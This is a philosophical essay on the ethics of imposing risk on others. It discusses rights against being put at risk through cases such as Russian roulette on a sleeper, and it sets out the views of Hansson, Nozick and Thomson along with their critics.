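# Rights against being put at risk, and the problem of risk for non-consequentialist ethics

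## Why does risk trouble ethics built on rights and duties?

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy that covers when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. It is fairly young. Moral philosophers have mostly studied acts whose results the agent knows in advance, and until recently they left uncertainty to decision theory, the study of rational choice. This neglect of uncertainty causes the most trouble for non-consequentialist theories, on which the rightness of an act depends on more than how good its results are. Many of these theories are built on rights and duties. Their supporters agree that nobody may kill or injure an innocent person at will, but they agree much less about acts that only might kill or injure someone, which include almost everything people do.

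Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes two such acts. Suppose that A puts one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at B's head and pulls the trigger. The hammer falls on an empty chamber, and B, who is asleep throughout, feels no fear. Now suppose that A drops a slice of bread into a toaster and presses the lever. B lives next door and could die if the toaster started a fire. Smith puts the chance that B will die because of A's toast in the order of one in billions. The toaster works as usual, and no fire starts.

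Neither act hurts anyone, but the game of roulette seems to wrong B and the toast does not. Smith points to several signs that usually accompany the infringement of a right. No amount of pleasure, A's or anyone else's, could justify the game. B or a third party could justifiably use force, even extreme force, to stop it. And the state could punish A, perhaps severely, if A had no strong reason or excuse. None of this holds for the toast. Smith treats these signs as defeasible evidence. A sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that B had a right, since states also punish tax evasion, and nobody looks for a particular person whom the evader wronged. But in the roulette case B is an obvious candidate, because B, on hearing of the game, would have a complaint that nobody else has.

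Both acts are what philosophers call pure risk impositions, acts that expose someone to a chance of harm but result in no harm, fear or distress. Cases have to be described carefully to count as pure. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, tells the roulette story with two housemates, and notes that if the shooter confesses the next morning, the other may take fright, buy a lock or move out. The game leads to these harms only through the confession. Without them, something still seems badly wrong, though it is hard to say what. Many theories of rights measure the stringency of a right by how much worse off its holder would be if others ignored it, which is why a right against torture outranks a right against a slap. The sleeping housemate ends up no worse off, so by that measure her right has no stringency, even though it seems very stringent.

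### Claims, infringements and absolute rights

The kind of right at issue here is the claim. Leif Wenar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, gives the standard definition, which goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld: one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to that person to do it. An employee has a claim against the employer to be paid, and a child has a claim against everyone else not to be abused. So to say that B had a claim against A's game is to say that A owed it to B not to play, not merely that A ought not to have played.

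It is sometimes permissible to act against a person's claim. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) gives the example of someone who suddenly needs a little of a drug to stay alive while the owner of a large supply is away on holiday. Taking the drug is plainly permissible, although the owner has a claim that others leave it alone. The taker then owes the owner compensation, but would owe none if the drug were not the owner's property. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher whose work recurs throughout this debate, distinguished between infringing a right, which is acting against it, and violating a right, which is infringing it without sufficient justification. The person who takes the drug infringes the owner's right without violating it.

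Philosophers called specificationists describe the case differently. They write the exceptions into the right, so on their view the owner never had a claim against a person in mortal need. They then struggle to explain why the taker owes anything afterwards, which was one of Thomson's objections.

An absolute right is one that nobody may permissibly infringe. Alan Gewirth defended one candidate, the right of all persons not to become victims of a homicidal project. Wenar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the objection that not even this right is absolute if someone may kill one person to save a billion. Rights that are not absolute can still take priority over other kinds of considerations. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, because a right overrides goals such as a gain in national wealth but can be overridden by a higher-ranking right.

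### The consequentialist answer

Consequentialists judge an act only by its results, and they have a simple procedure for results that are uncertain. List the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add the products:

expected value = p(x₁) · u(x₁) + p(x₂) · u(x₂) + …

Here p is the probability of an outcome and u its value, and the right act is the one with the highest total. Expected harm is calculated the same way, by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. If a death counts as one unit of harm and the revolver has six chambers, roulette carries an expected harm of 1/6. The toast, with a one-in-a-billion chance of death, carries about 167 million times less. The consequentialist can therefore permit the toast, because a small pleasure can outweigh a billionth of a death, and forbid the roulette, because a thrill cannot outweigh a sixth of one. Consequentialism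 reaches these intuitive verdicts without a cutoff or a special doctrine about risk, which is an advantage that rival theories have to match.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, uses seat belts to illustrate an argument for the procedure. If 300 road deaths a year are expected in a region with compulsory belts and 400 with optional ones, then compulsory belts will save about 100 people a year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Hansson adds that the argument does not carry over to a single decision about a rare event, where nothing evens out. If that event were a nuclear war, the outcomes of other decisions could not balance it out either.

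Believers in rights object instead that the sum leaves out who bears the risk and who gains from it. Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the population exceed the total cost of its health risks. The people who live beside it bear all of the risk but get only a small share of the benefits.

Hansson's entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second, clearer case. One option exposes a single person to a 0.9 chance of death, and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the rule favours exposing the single person. Yet if the hundred risks are independent, spreading the danger gives a better than one-in-three chance that nobody dies, and no one has to face a 0.9 chance of death. Hansson thinks a concern for fairness could reasonably favour spreading it. The case is not decisive,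 since a consequentialist can reply that spreading the danger adds 0.1 expected deaths, and that those deaths matter too.

Suppose that A broadcasts the roulette game and a large audience enjoys it. If the audience is large enough, its total pleasure outweighs a one-in-six chance of death, and the consequentialist has to approve. By Smith's first mark of a right, no such total could justify the game. Warren Quinn, whom Wenar quotes, explains this kind of resistance by saying that a person's body and mind are parts of that person, so it is fitting that the person have the main say over what others do to them, whether or not this best promotes human welfare.

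A consequentialist could try to accommodate the objection by counting the infringement of a right as one more bad outcome. Hansson allows that outcomes can be described that broadly. But the moral significance of taking a risk is not a property of any one of the outcomes that might follow. The gamble itself seemed objectionable, and when the chamber is empty, the outcome contains no killing to count.

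### Duties for known outcomes

A believer in rights who rejects the sum needs something to replace it, and the familiar list of rights and duties does not supply it. Hansson traces this gap to an old division of labour. Moral philosophers assess acts as though each had one known result (in Hansson's phrase, "ethics still lives in a Newtonian world"). Decision theorists then add probabilities to those assessments and work out what it is rational to do.

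Hansson calls the resulting difficulty the causal dilution problem. Given the verdicts that followers of a moral theory reach about acts whose properties are well determined, what verdicts should they reach about probabilistic mixtures of those acts? For a theory of rights, the problem is to determine which rights people hold against acts that may or may not harm them, given the rights they hold against acts that are sure to harm them. The same problem arises for duties.

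The division of labour works only if moral judgements about cases with certain outcomes, together with the probabilities, settle all the other cases. Hansson doubts that they do. Throwing a brick from a high building at somebody below differs morally from throwing one without first making sure that nobody is below, and it is not obvious how a calculation of probabilities could express the difference. The chance of a hit might be the same in both cases, if the first thrower has poor aim and the second throws onto a busy street. Intention matters, and so do consent and whose life is at stake. Risking one's own life to make a fortune is not like risking somebody else's.

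Knowing what a theory of risk has to take into account does not settle which rights people have. The most direct way to extend rights to risk would be to say that if B has a right that A not bring about some outcome, B also has a right that A not raise the probability of that outcome, even slightly. Hansson rejects this because society could not function under it. For example, A could not drive a car in the town where B lives. In 2004 Hansson knew of no solution to this problem for theories of rights or of duties.

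### What might happen and what will happen

"Might kill" is also ambiguous. Once the cylinder stops turning, either the bullet lies under the hammer or it does not. If it does not, anyone who could see into the gun would know that the sleeper was in no danger. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) sets out a general argument of this kind by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose that about 25% of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work fall ill. At least in a deterministic world, each man either has the characteristics that allow the toxin to harm him or lacks them. The 25% figure is true of the group, and we speak of an individual man's risk only because we do not know whether he will fall ill.

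Suppose, then, that the duty not to kill concerns what will in fact happen. On that view the roulette player kept the duty, and a blameless person may break it. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman 2006) discusses Thomson's case of a woman who turns on her stove and by accident causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held both that the woman ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. A duty of this kind also gives people little guidance. Hansson describes an engineer who sends a very heavy transport over a bridge without reinforcing it, at a 50% risk of collapse, and the bridge holds. Judged by the actual result, the engineer did the right thing, which few people will believe, and the engineer had no way of knowing beforehand that the bridge would hold.

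The other possibility is that the duty concerns what is likely on the agent's evidence. Then the roulette player breaks it and the woman at the stove does not, which seems right. The evidence can be more than a hunch. Bowen points out that people can be fully informed ex ante, about everything that bears on a choice before they make it, without being informed ex post, about how it turns out. Someone who knows all about the revolver and how fairly it spins will still put the chance at one in six, and only knowledge of the outcome would remove the risk. This looks like the better reading for a duty that has to guide conduct, but a duty about likelihood has to specify how much likelihood is too much, which "do not kill" never had to do.

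### A right against every risk or against none

McCarthy gives a reason not to escape the problem too quickly by saying that A acted wrongly but B's rights had nothing to do with it. Whether someone may impose a risk often depends on consent, and if the risk leads to harm, the person who imposed it often owes compensation. Other people may sometimes use force to stop someone from imposing a risk, and governments may punish those who do. Consent, compensation, self-defence and punishment are central to rights, so it would be surprising if rights against harm had no important connection with the morality of risking harm. This does not prove that rights are involved, but it puts the burden of argument on those who would leave them out.

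Almost everyone who believes in rights accepts the Harm Thesis, the view that people have a claim against others not to be harmed by them. If this is B's only relevant claim, the roulette player did not infringe it, because B was not harmed. Someone could play the game every night on a different sleeper and infringe only the rights of the one the gun finally killed.

The stronger Risk Thesis is the view that people have a claim against others not to be put at any risk of harm, however small. This explains B's complaint in the roulette case, but it also gives B, and everyone else the fire might reach, the same kind of complaint about the toast. If such claims are absolute, hardly any ordinary activity is permissible, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Philosophers disagree about whether allowing good enough reasons to outweigh these claims would avoid the problem.

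Steigleder accepts that a right against all risks would have "entirely implausible consequences", but also that nobody who takes rights seriously can regard imposing risks as generally unobjectionable. A right against only some risks would avoid both problems, but its defenders then have to answer Robert Nozick's 1974 question of how slight a probability of harm one person can impose on another and still violate a right.

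## Why did Nozick think risk was a serious problem for natural rights?

Nozick (1974) raised his question about slight probabilities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a book about whether any state can be legitimate. He begins from the view that people have natural rights, which they hold whether or not any government recognises them. Some anarchists share that view and argue that every state violates these rights, because it stops people from enforcing their own rights and makes some people pay for the protection of others. Nozick answers with a hypothetical history in which people without a government hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate each territory and eventually becomes a minimal state, which protects everyone there against force, theft and fraud and does little else. If no step in this history violates anyone's rights, the anarchists are wrong that every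 state must violate rights.

The problem of risk arises because some people, whom Nozick calls independents, refuse to hire the agency. They punish whoever they think has wronged them, and sometimes they will punish the wrong person. The agency could wait and punish their mistakes afterwards, but by then a client may be dead. To say whether the agency may step in earlier, Nozick needs a general account of when people may forbid acts that only might violate rights, and he tries to give one in Chapter 4 of the book.

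### Crossing a boundary

Nozick pictures each person's rights as a line around that person in moral space. Other people cross the line when, for example, they hit the person or take the person's car. Crossing it with the person's consent violates no rights, as when a surgeon has permission to operate. Nozick asks why we should forbid any crossings without consent, rather than allow them as long as the victim is compensated, and why we should not forbid them all. To forbid an act, in his usage, is to penalise the offender as well as make them pay compensation. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened.

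Nozick would forbid some boundary crossings partly because he sees no reason why the person who crosses should get all the gain from the exchange. Suppose that A would pay up to $1,000 to hold a party in B's garden, and B would agree for anything over $200. If A has to ask first, they will settle on a price somewhere in between. If A may hold the party and pay afterwards, A owes B only $200 and keeps the whole $800 gain. A court could try to award the price they would have agreed on, but the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

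The other main reason is fear. Someone who hears that a stranger broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the stranger lucky. But the same person would probably spend the month afraid if told, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will pay you $2,000." Attackers could compensate their victims for this fear too. But if assault were legal as long as attackers paid compensation, many people who were never attacked would still be afraid, and no particular attacker would owe them anything. Nozick concludes that a society may forbid acts that people fear even when they know they will be fully compensated. This reason does not apply to acts that few people would fear if they expected compensation, such as someone borrowing their car without permission.

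Nozick admits that this explanation may not be very deep. If people who grew up among frequent assaults got used to them, they would stop being afraid, and the reason for the prohibition would disappear. The argument also does not easily explain what is wrong with playing Russian roulette on a sleeper, who feels no fear. It can still condemn the game, because people would be afraid to go to sleep in a society that allowed it. But that objection is about the public's fear, and the sleeper seems to have a complaint of her own.

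Nozick sees several problems with forbidding every crossing without consent. Penalties for accidents would make life insecure even for careful people. Sometimes nobody can ask for consent, because nobody knows who the victim will be. Sometimes asking is possible but very difficult, as when the person concerned has gone into a monastery for six months under a vow of silence. It seems wasteful to forbid such an act if it brings great benefits and the damage can be paid for. Yet Nozick does not think efficiency is enough to justify a crossing, since the person who crosses is still using someone else as a means. He would allow such acts only if their benefits are great enough, and he concedes that he has no precise principle for deciding when they are.

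### Many small risks

A large number of risky acts would frighten any sensible person, even if each one is too unlikely to harm anyone to cause fear by itself. Suppose each of a thousand factories exposes B to a one-in-100,000 chance of death every year. B has little reason to worry about any one of them, but together they carry a risk of about one in a hundred. Closing one factory would make no noticeable difference to B. Nozick thinks fear is a reason to forbid the acts taken together, but that forbidding every one of them would be needlessly strict, since some could continue without ill effect.

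Somebody therefore has to choose which acts may continue. A government could tax them all, or license the most valuable ones. Nozick compares mining and railways with compulsory Russian roulette. If the gun has enough chambers, the game is no more dangerous to its target than a train is to a passer-by. A society might still allow trains and forbid the game, because trains are worth the risk. Without a government, nobody is entitled to make that decision for everyone. On Nozick's view, people cannot create such an authority just by forming a group, because a group has only the rights its members bring to it.

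They also cannot rely on voluntary limits. If most factory owners agree to cut back, each owner does best by staying out of the agreement and letting the others cut back. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had proposed a principle that would help: people who benefit from others' restraint in a joint scheme owe the same restraint. Nozick rejects it. He imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to entertain the street for a day. He thinks someone who has enjoyed the broadcasts but never agreed to the scheme does not have to give up a day when their turn comes.

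In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1977), Rabinowitz traced difficulties of this kind to an assumption he called the force principle. It holds that the same principles determine when a state may use force and when a single person may use force in a world without institutions. Someone who accepts it will be reluctant to accept what Rabinowitz calls law-bound principles, which bind people without their consent and which only an enforceable public rule can satisfy. He argues that, as a result, Nozick's account of when people may forbid non-aggressive acts that threaten rights is "radically mistaken".

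Cumulative risk is a good test of this criticism. If only six hundred of a thousand factories can keep operating, any fair way of choosing them, such as a lottery or a quota, needs a rule that also binds the owners who voted against it. No single person could impose that rule on everyone else. Nozick says that people may band together to forbid a dangerous total of activities, but that no person or group is entitled to pick who may carry on. So unless every owner agrees, people have a right to forbid the total but no rightful way to exercise it.

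### A single cutoff for expected harm

Even for one act and one potential victim, Nozick still has to say how slight a probability is enough. It would be crude to choose one probability for all harms, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruise is much less serious than a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. He therefore considers a cutoff in expected harm, on which an act violates B's rights if

p × H ≥ t

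Here p is the probability that the act will harm B, H is the size of the harm, and t is a value that is the same for all acts. The smallest p at which the act violates B's rights is then t/H, which falls as the harm gets worse.

The difficulty is choosing t. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. The probability of loss in a certain theft is 1, so t cannot be greater than the harm of losing a penny. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a death is as bad as losing a billion pennies, or ten million dollars. If t is one penny, any act with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of killing B violates B's rights. Ordinary roulette is far above that cutoff, but driving past B on a narrow road might well be above it too. If stealing half a penny also violates rights, the cutoff falls to one in two billion, and if stealing anything at all does, t falls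 towards zero and every risk becomes a violation.

Raising t has the opposite effect. If t is a thousand pennies, B has no right against risks of death below one in a million, which permits more driving. But then anybody can take $9.99 from B's wallet without violating B's rights.

A defender of the cutoff could apply it only to uncertain harms and keep the strict rule for certain ones. Then an act with a 99 per cent chance of costing B nine dollars would violate no right, while an act that was sure to cost B a penny would. But the first is clearly worse for B to face. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to draw the line. Without one, the location of people's boundaries is left unspecified, which is why he calls risk a serious problem for natural rights.

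In a footnote, Nozick suggests that the question may be badly posed. Probabilities vary continuously, so any threshold between 0 and 1 will look arbitrary to someone who considers only probability. A better theory might start from other considerations and might forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. Nozick had no such theory in 1974 and said nobody else had produced a satisfactory one, though philosophers have since proposed several thresholds.

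### Who should be paid?

Without a precise line, Nozick lists three ways in which people could treat an act that risks crossing a boundary:

1. They could forbid it and punish it, even if it turns out to cross no boundary.
2. They could permit it, provided the agent compensates those whose boundaries it actually crosses.
3. They could permit it, provided the agent compensates everyone it exposes to the risk.

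Suppose an act exposes 10,000 people to a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $50,000, and one of them loses it. An agent who owes compensation only for actual harm pays that person $50,000, while one who owes compensation for exposure pays everyone $5. The total is the same, and the 10,000 people could pool their payments and give the full $50,000 to the person who suffered the loss. Nozick thinks paying everyone is plausible if exposing people to a risk already crosses their boundaries, a view McCarthy later defended. But calculating and delivering all those small payments would be enormously expensive.

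Death is the hardest case, because nobody can compensate the victim afterwards. Nozick suggests that people could sell in advance the right to any compensation their estates would receive for their deaths. If the compensation were $1 million and the risk of death one in 10,000, a company would pay up to $100 for that right, and the seller could enjoy the money while alive. Everyone might find this reasonable beforehand, but it would still not fully compensate the person who died. Nozick also considers a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which people permit one another to impose normal risks, without payment. This would be much cheaper to run, but unfair to some people, such as children who die before they are old enough to impose comparable risks on others.

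Pollution is a harder case for the view of rights as boundaries, because smoke enters other people's houses and lungs. Nozick thinks forbidding all pollution would rule out too much, so he would permit polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs and have those who benefit compensate those who suffer. An airline, for instance, could pay to soundproof the houses near an airport and compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value. If a polluter imposes a cost of twenty cents on every person in the United States, nobody has a reason to sue alone, so Nozick suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the public.

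This proposal gives the victims more than the consequentialist sum does, because they actually get paid. However, whether the smoke may cross their boundaries at all depends on a comparison of costs and benefits. A person who would refuse the smoke at any price cannot veto it, though a boundary seemed to provide that power.

### The principle of compensation

Some people who impose risks could never pay for the harm they might do. Forbidding every risky act by people without enough money or insurance would leave little of a free society, but allowing all such acts would expose others to harm that might never be compensated. Nozick's main example is an epileptic who wants to drive. Any given epileptic might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and a ban is a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars. The ban makes other road users safer, but leaves the epileptic to pay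 for alternatives such as taxis.

Nozick proposes that those who gain from the ban should compensate the person who suffers from it. They need not cover the full cost of taxis, because driving costs money too. If taxis cost the epileptic $5,000 a year and a car would have cost $3,000, those who gain owe the epileptic $2,000 a year.

The proposal to compensate people for banning their risky activities needs a limit. Nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on them, or a manufacturer for stopping it from using a dangerous process next to their homes. Nozick first tries restricting compensation to activities that almost everyone engages in, such as driving. But almost everyone also has fun and earns a living, and the roulette and the process can be described as dangerous ways of doing those things. He therefore asks whether a ban disadvantages someone compared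 with the normal situation. A manufacturer with other profitable methods is not disadvantaged. But if a person could enjoy nothing in life except playing Russian roulette on others with a gun of 100,000 chambers, Nozick allows that the people who stopped the game might owe that person compensation.

The resulting principle of compensation holds that people who forbid acts that only might harm them must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. An obvious objection is that they either have a right to forbid the act, and so owe nothing, or have no such right, and so should stop forbidding it. Nozick replies that they may have a right to forbid it only if they pay compensation. He does not require them to buy the other person's agreement, because someone who is paid merely to stop endangering others, like a blackmailer who is paid for silence, gives them nothing they would lack if he had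 never had anything to do with them.

The principle does not specify how dangerous an act has to be before people may forbid it. Nozick hopes that the duty to pay will help settle this, since people will not pay for a ban that is worth less to them than the loss it causes the person banned. But what people will pay for safety depends partly on their wealth, so a poor neighbourhood might have to put up with a danger that a rich one could afford to forbid. Nozick says that he is not completely comfortable relying on a principle whose details he has not worked out.

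### Unreliable justice and the minimal state

The argument for the state depends on treating the independents like the epileptic. Suppose an independent decides who is guilty by reading tea leaves. Even if the independent does this only once in ten years and frightens nobody, Nozick thinks others may stop it. Like the roulette player, the independent endangers people whether or not the procedure goes wrong on a particular occasion.

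If the tea leaves happen to pick out a real thief, he deserves the punishment, and it is not clear that he has a right against it. If he has none, a protection agency that acts only on rights its clients have given it would have no right to stop the punishment. Nozick therefore proposes that if people know an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition held, they may not do it until they have put themselves in the best feasible position to find out that the condition holds. The tea-leaf reader has not established that the thief is guilty, so the punishment is wrong even if it violates none of the thief's rights. Nozick leaves open whether people also have a right to a reliable procedure.

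The same principle would forbid the roulette player to fire without checking the chamber, since the player knows that firing would violate the sleeper's rights unless the chamber were empty. We could therefore say that a harmless gamble was wrong without saying that it violated a right. But if the principle applied to every risk, it would also forbid making toast without first taking the toaster apart to make sure that it cannot start a fire. Nozick does not apply the principle that widely, but he does not say what limits it.

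The agency's ban on punishing its clients by unreliable methods leaves the independents less able to defend themselves. Under the principle of compensation, the agency owes them something for this, and the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them against its own clients, at a reduced price if they cannot afford the full one. The agency is now the only effective judge of who may use force in the territory, and it protects nearly everyone there. Nozick calls this a minimal state. Its paying clients help pay for the independents' protection, but as compensation for the ban rather than to redistribute wealth.

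### The libertarian and anarchist replies

Many of Nozick's first critics were anarchists who agreed with him about natural rights. One was the economist Murray Rothbard, who had first interested Nozick in anarchism. Rothbard's critique, Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, allows force only against someone directly engaged in an overt act of aggression. He argues that once people can use force against merely risky acts, there is no stopping point. By his account, the same reasoning would justify banning alcohol and compensating drinkers with free grape juice, since people commit more crimes and drive worse when they drink.

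Nozick could answer that grape juice does not make up for the loss, and that nobody could afford to compensate a whole class of likely offenders for years in detention. That limit is real, but its strength depends on how one measures disadvantage, which Nozick never settles. Rothbard also thinks that most risks cannot be measured, because only uniform, repeated events such as lotteries and wheel spins have definite probabilities. If he is right, a cutoff in expected harm would be useless for most human conduct. But Russian roulette has a measurable risk, and its wrongness still needs an explanation when the gun does not go off.

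Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, develops Rothbard's rule in a way that could separate prohibited risks from permitted ones without choosing a probability threshold. Warren distinguishes acts that others can reasonably judge to be starting a boundary crossing, as when an armed robber tries to enter a house, from acts that only raise the probability of one, as when known robbers meet for pizza. People may defend themselves against the robber at the door even if the gun turns out to be a toy. By this test, the roulette player is plausibly an aggressor and the person making toast is not. But many dangerous people attack no one, and Warren concedes that the idea of an aggressive act would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, which are among the risks that most need a rule.

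Other objections concern the compensation. The legal scholar Randy Barnett, whom Warren quotes, argued that compensation cannot make an aggression permissible in the way that paying a price in advance can make an exchange permissible. Warren thinks this is somewhat unfair to Nozick, who holds that in certain cases of risk a ban with compensation violates no right. But Warren doubts that there is any correct amount of compensation when the parties have not bargained, and finds it worse that the offer is supposed to count even when the independent refuses it. The anarchist writer Roy Childs complained more bluntly that the state itself is all that people get in return for submitting to it.

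Warren's broadest criticism is that Nozick cannot keep his exceptions small. If nobody may cross a boundary without consent, except in a few special cases such as averting a catastrophe, then the state is unjustified. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff added that such strict rights would leave people hardly able to move. Warren argues that if risk and compensation create further exceptions, rights become one more item in a calculation of costs and benefits. Nozick wrote in 1989 that his earlier libertarian position seemed to him "seriously inadequate", and Warren reads this change of mind as the natural result of the exceptions he had allowed in 1974.

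The criticism works well against Nozick's account of pollution, where the calculation decides whether the crossing may happen, but it goes too far as a claim about all rights. As in the case of the life-saving drug, a right can give way and still matter, because whoever crosses it owes something to the person who holds it. Nozick lacked an account of which risks people have a right against at all, and he needed one before he could say when such a right gives way or what anyone owes for crossing it.

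## Why did Thomson explain wrongful risk without a right against it?

Nozick looked for a line between risks that violate rights and risks that do not. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) suggested that we don't need one, because we can explain why some risks are wrong without supposing that anybody has a claim against them. On her view, playing Russian roulette on a sleeper is wrong, but not because it infringes a claim the sleeper has. This position depends on her earlier arguments, in the same chapter on harm, that people have a claim against any harm that others cause them, even by accident, and that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, including facts the person has no way of knowing.

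### The light switch

Earlier in the book Thomson argues that people have claims against bodily intrusion, such as being hit. A claim against harm does not follow from this, even though blows often cause harm. Suppose that a blow would knock someone against a lever that rings church bells. The victim has a claim against the blow but not against the ringing of the bells, which anyone may cause by pressing the lever. So a claim against an act need not extend to everything the act brings about. But Thomson thinks that if someone has a claim that others not bring about a result, they also have a claim against any act that would bring it about.

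She therefore proposes the Harm Thesis as a separate principle and tests it with an example. A man comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hall. One evening, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this causes a small flash of lightning in the house next door, which badly burns his neighbour. If the Harm Thesis is true, the man infringed a claim of his neighbour's by turning on the light. Many people will resist this conclusion because he was in no way at fault.

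Thomson replies that people can infringe claims without fault. A manufacturer might promise a hundred widgets to each of two companies and then find, through no fault of its own, that it can make only a hundred in time, so it has to infringe at least one company's claim. She also points out that if the man had known what the switch would do and flipped it anyway, he would clearly have infringed a claim. She does not see how the neighbour could have a claim that the man not flip the switch culpably without also having a claim that he not flip it at all. But a duty to take reasonable care is roughly a duty not to act culpably, and a person can fulfil it and still cause an accident.

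Her main argument concerns the word "ought". A father whose baby has a fever concludes, after thinking very carefully, that he should starve the baby, and the baby dies. A doctor might tell him that it was not his fault, but would add that he ought to have given the baby aspirin. The father's mistake excuses him but does not make his conclusion true. Similarly, if onlookers know what the light switch will do, it would be odd for them to tell the man that he ought not to flip it if they warn him about the flash, but that he may flip it if they keep quiet. Thomson therefore uses "ought" objectively, and she treats claims the same way.

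This makes claims against harm very broad. Thomson imagines a neighbour who remarks on a blisteringly hot day, "Hot enough for you?" The listener is so enraged that he shoots the mailman in the foot. She holds that the neighbour caused the mailman's injury and infringed a claim of his. In *Causality and Rights*, Thomson (1987) had described a man who throws a brick at someone waiting for a bus. The brick bounces off a passer-by and hits the person at the bus stop, who loses an eye. She argued that the passer-by helped to cause the injury by walking past, but infringed nobody's right. That verdict seems hard to reconcile with the Harm Thesis, since by 1990 she thought that neither innocence nor a freakish chain of causes prevents an infringement.

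### A log in the highway

The Harm Thesis does not cover risks that do not result in harm. In Thomson's example, a landowner clearing logs off his land doesn't care where he throws them, and one lands on the public highway. A man walking to work sees the log in time and does not trip. The landowner still seems to have acted wrongly. The Risk Thesis would explain this simply, and Thomson says it would be a boon to moral theorists if it were true.

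Thomson considers one argument for the Risk Thesis, which starts from people's preferences. Many people would rather suffer a bruise for certain than face even a small chance of death. Thomson says that making a bad outcome probable for someone puts that person at a disadvantage. If we measure disadvantages the way she measures chances of benefit, the size of a disadvantage is the expected harm the act adds. If putting people at a disadvantage were itself a way of harming them, the Harm Thesis would give them a claim against it, and the Risk Thesis would follow.

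Thomson rejects this argument because she finds no harm. The walker got to work uninjured, and a person who sleeps through a game of roulette and never hears of it has not suffered either. The preference for a bruise shows that the game is a worse prospect, not that it leaves its target worse off. After the hammer falls on an empty chamber, the sleeper would presumably rather have had the game than the bruise. Several philosophers have since argued that a risk can itself be a harm, though Rowe argues in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* that three of these attempts fail.

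Thomson objects that the Risk Thesis implies too many claims. The landowner may have imposed a risk on the man who walks past every morning, and on others who sometimes do. But someone in Hong Kong that day could also have changed plans, flown in and tripped over the log. If every risk infringes a claim, the landowner infringed a claim of everyone in the universe who could have reached the highway. Thomson writes that "we might well prefer that our theory of rights avoid saying this."

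This objection is mild, and it is different from the paralysis problem. Thomson does not think that all claims are absolute, so she could accept an enormous number of them without forbidding much, as McCarthy later argued in defence of the Risk Thesis. She also accepts some infringements that are nearly as surprising, such as the one by the man who turned on his light. The difference is presumably that his neighbour was burned while nothing happened to the person in Hong Kong, but nothing happened to the sleeper either. Mooney (1992), in a review also titled *The Realm of Rights*, complained that Thomson gives readers no principled method for cases where intuition fails. She offers no further argument to a reader who does not share her preference about Hong Kong.

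The High-Risk Thesis would leave out the person in Hong Kong, but Thomson asks how we should measure the risks. Like Nozick, she thinks the measure must reflect both how bad the harm is and how likely it is. In roulette, the harm is death, and its probability is the number of bullets divided by the number of chambers. In the log case, the walker might have bruised himself, broken an arm, or broken his neck and died. Since there is no single harm that the landowner risked, Thomson concludes that there is no such thing as the size of the risk he imposed.

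That conclusion is too quick. McCarthy measures a risk of several harms by adding up the expected harm of each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a bruise counts as 1 unit of harm, a broken arm as 100 and a death as 100,000. If the log gives the walker a one-in-100 chance of a bruise, a one-in-1,000 chance of a broken arm and a one-in-a-million chance of death, the expected harm is

(0.01 × 1) + (0.001 × 100) + (0.000001 × 100,000) = 0.21

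On the same scale, Russian roulette with one bullet and six chambers comes to about 16,667. People may disagree about how many bruises are as bad as a death, but any comparison of harms has that problem. A bullet can also blind or paralyse someone without killing them, so if a risk of several harms had no size, the risk in roulette would have none either. Thomson's own explanation of why roulette is wrong appeals to a high risk of harm, so she needs that risk to have a size. Like a defender of the High-Risk Thesis, she has to say how high a risk must be to count as high.

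### Wrong without a claim

Thomson holds that the roulette player acted wrongly by imposing a high risk of harm on the sleeper when nothing in the circumstances made this permissible. She supports this by comparing chances of harm with chances of benefit. Suppose that kicking one man will very probably save another man's life. Someone kicks him, but the other man dies anyway. The kick caused pain and did no good, yet most of us would call it permissible because of the chance that it would save a life. Thomson admits that she knows of no good argument for or against this verdict. But if a chance of benefit can make an act permissible when no benefit follows, a chance of harm can presumably make an act wrong when no harm follows.

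Thomson has another reason to think that people can act wrongly without infringing a claim. Suppose a woman leaves her baby on a stranger's doorstep on a cold night. The stranger goes to bed early, unaware of the baby, and finds it dead in the morning. In the objective sense, the stranger ought to have taken the baby in. But Thomson thinks that nobody has a claim that others save them, so the stranger did not infringe one. The stranger will still shudder at the memory for years, as will the man who burned his neighbour. The philosopher Bernard Williams had drawn attention to the regret people feel for harms they cause without fault. Thomson concludes from the baby's case that this regret is a response to not having done what one ought, rather than to having infringed a claim.

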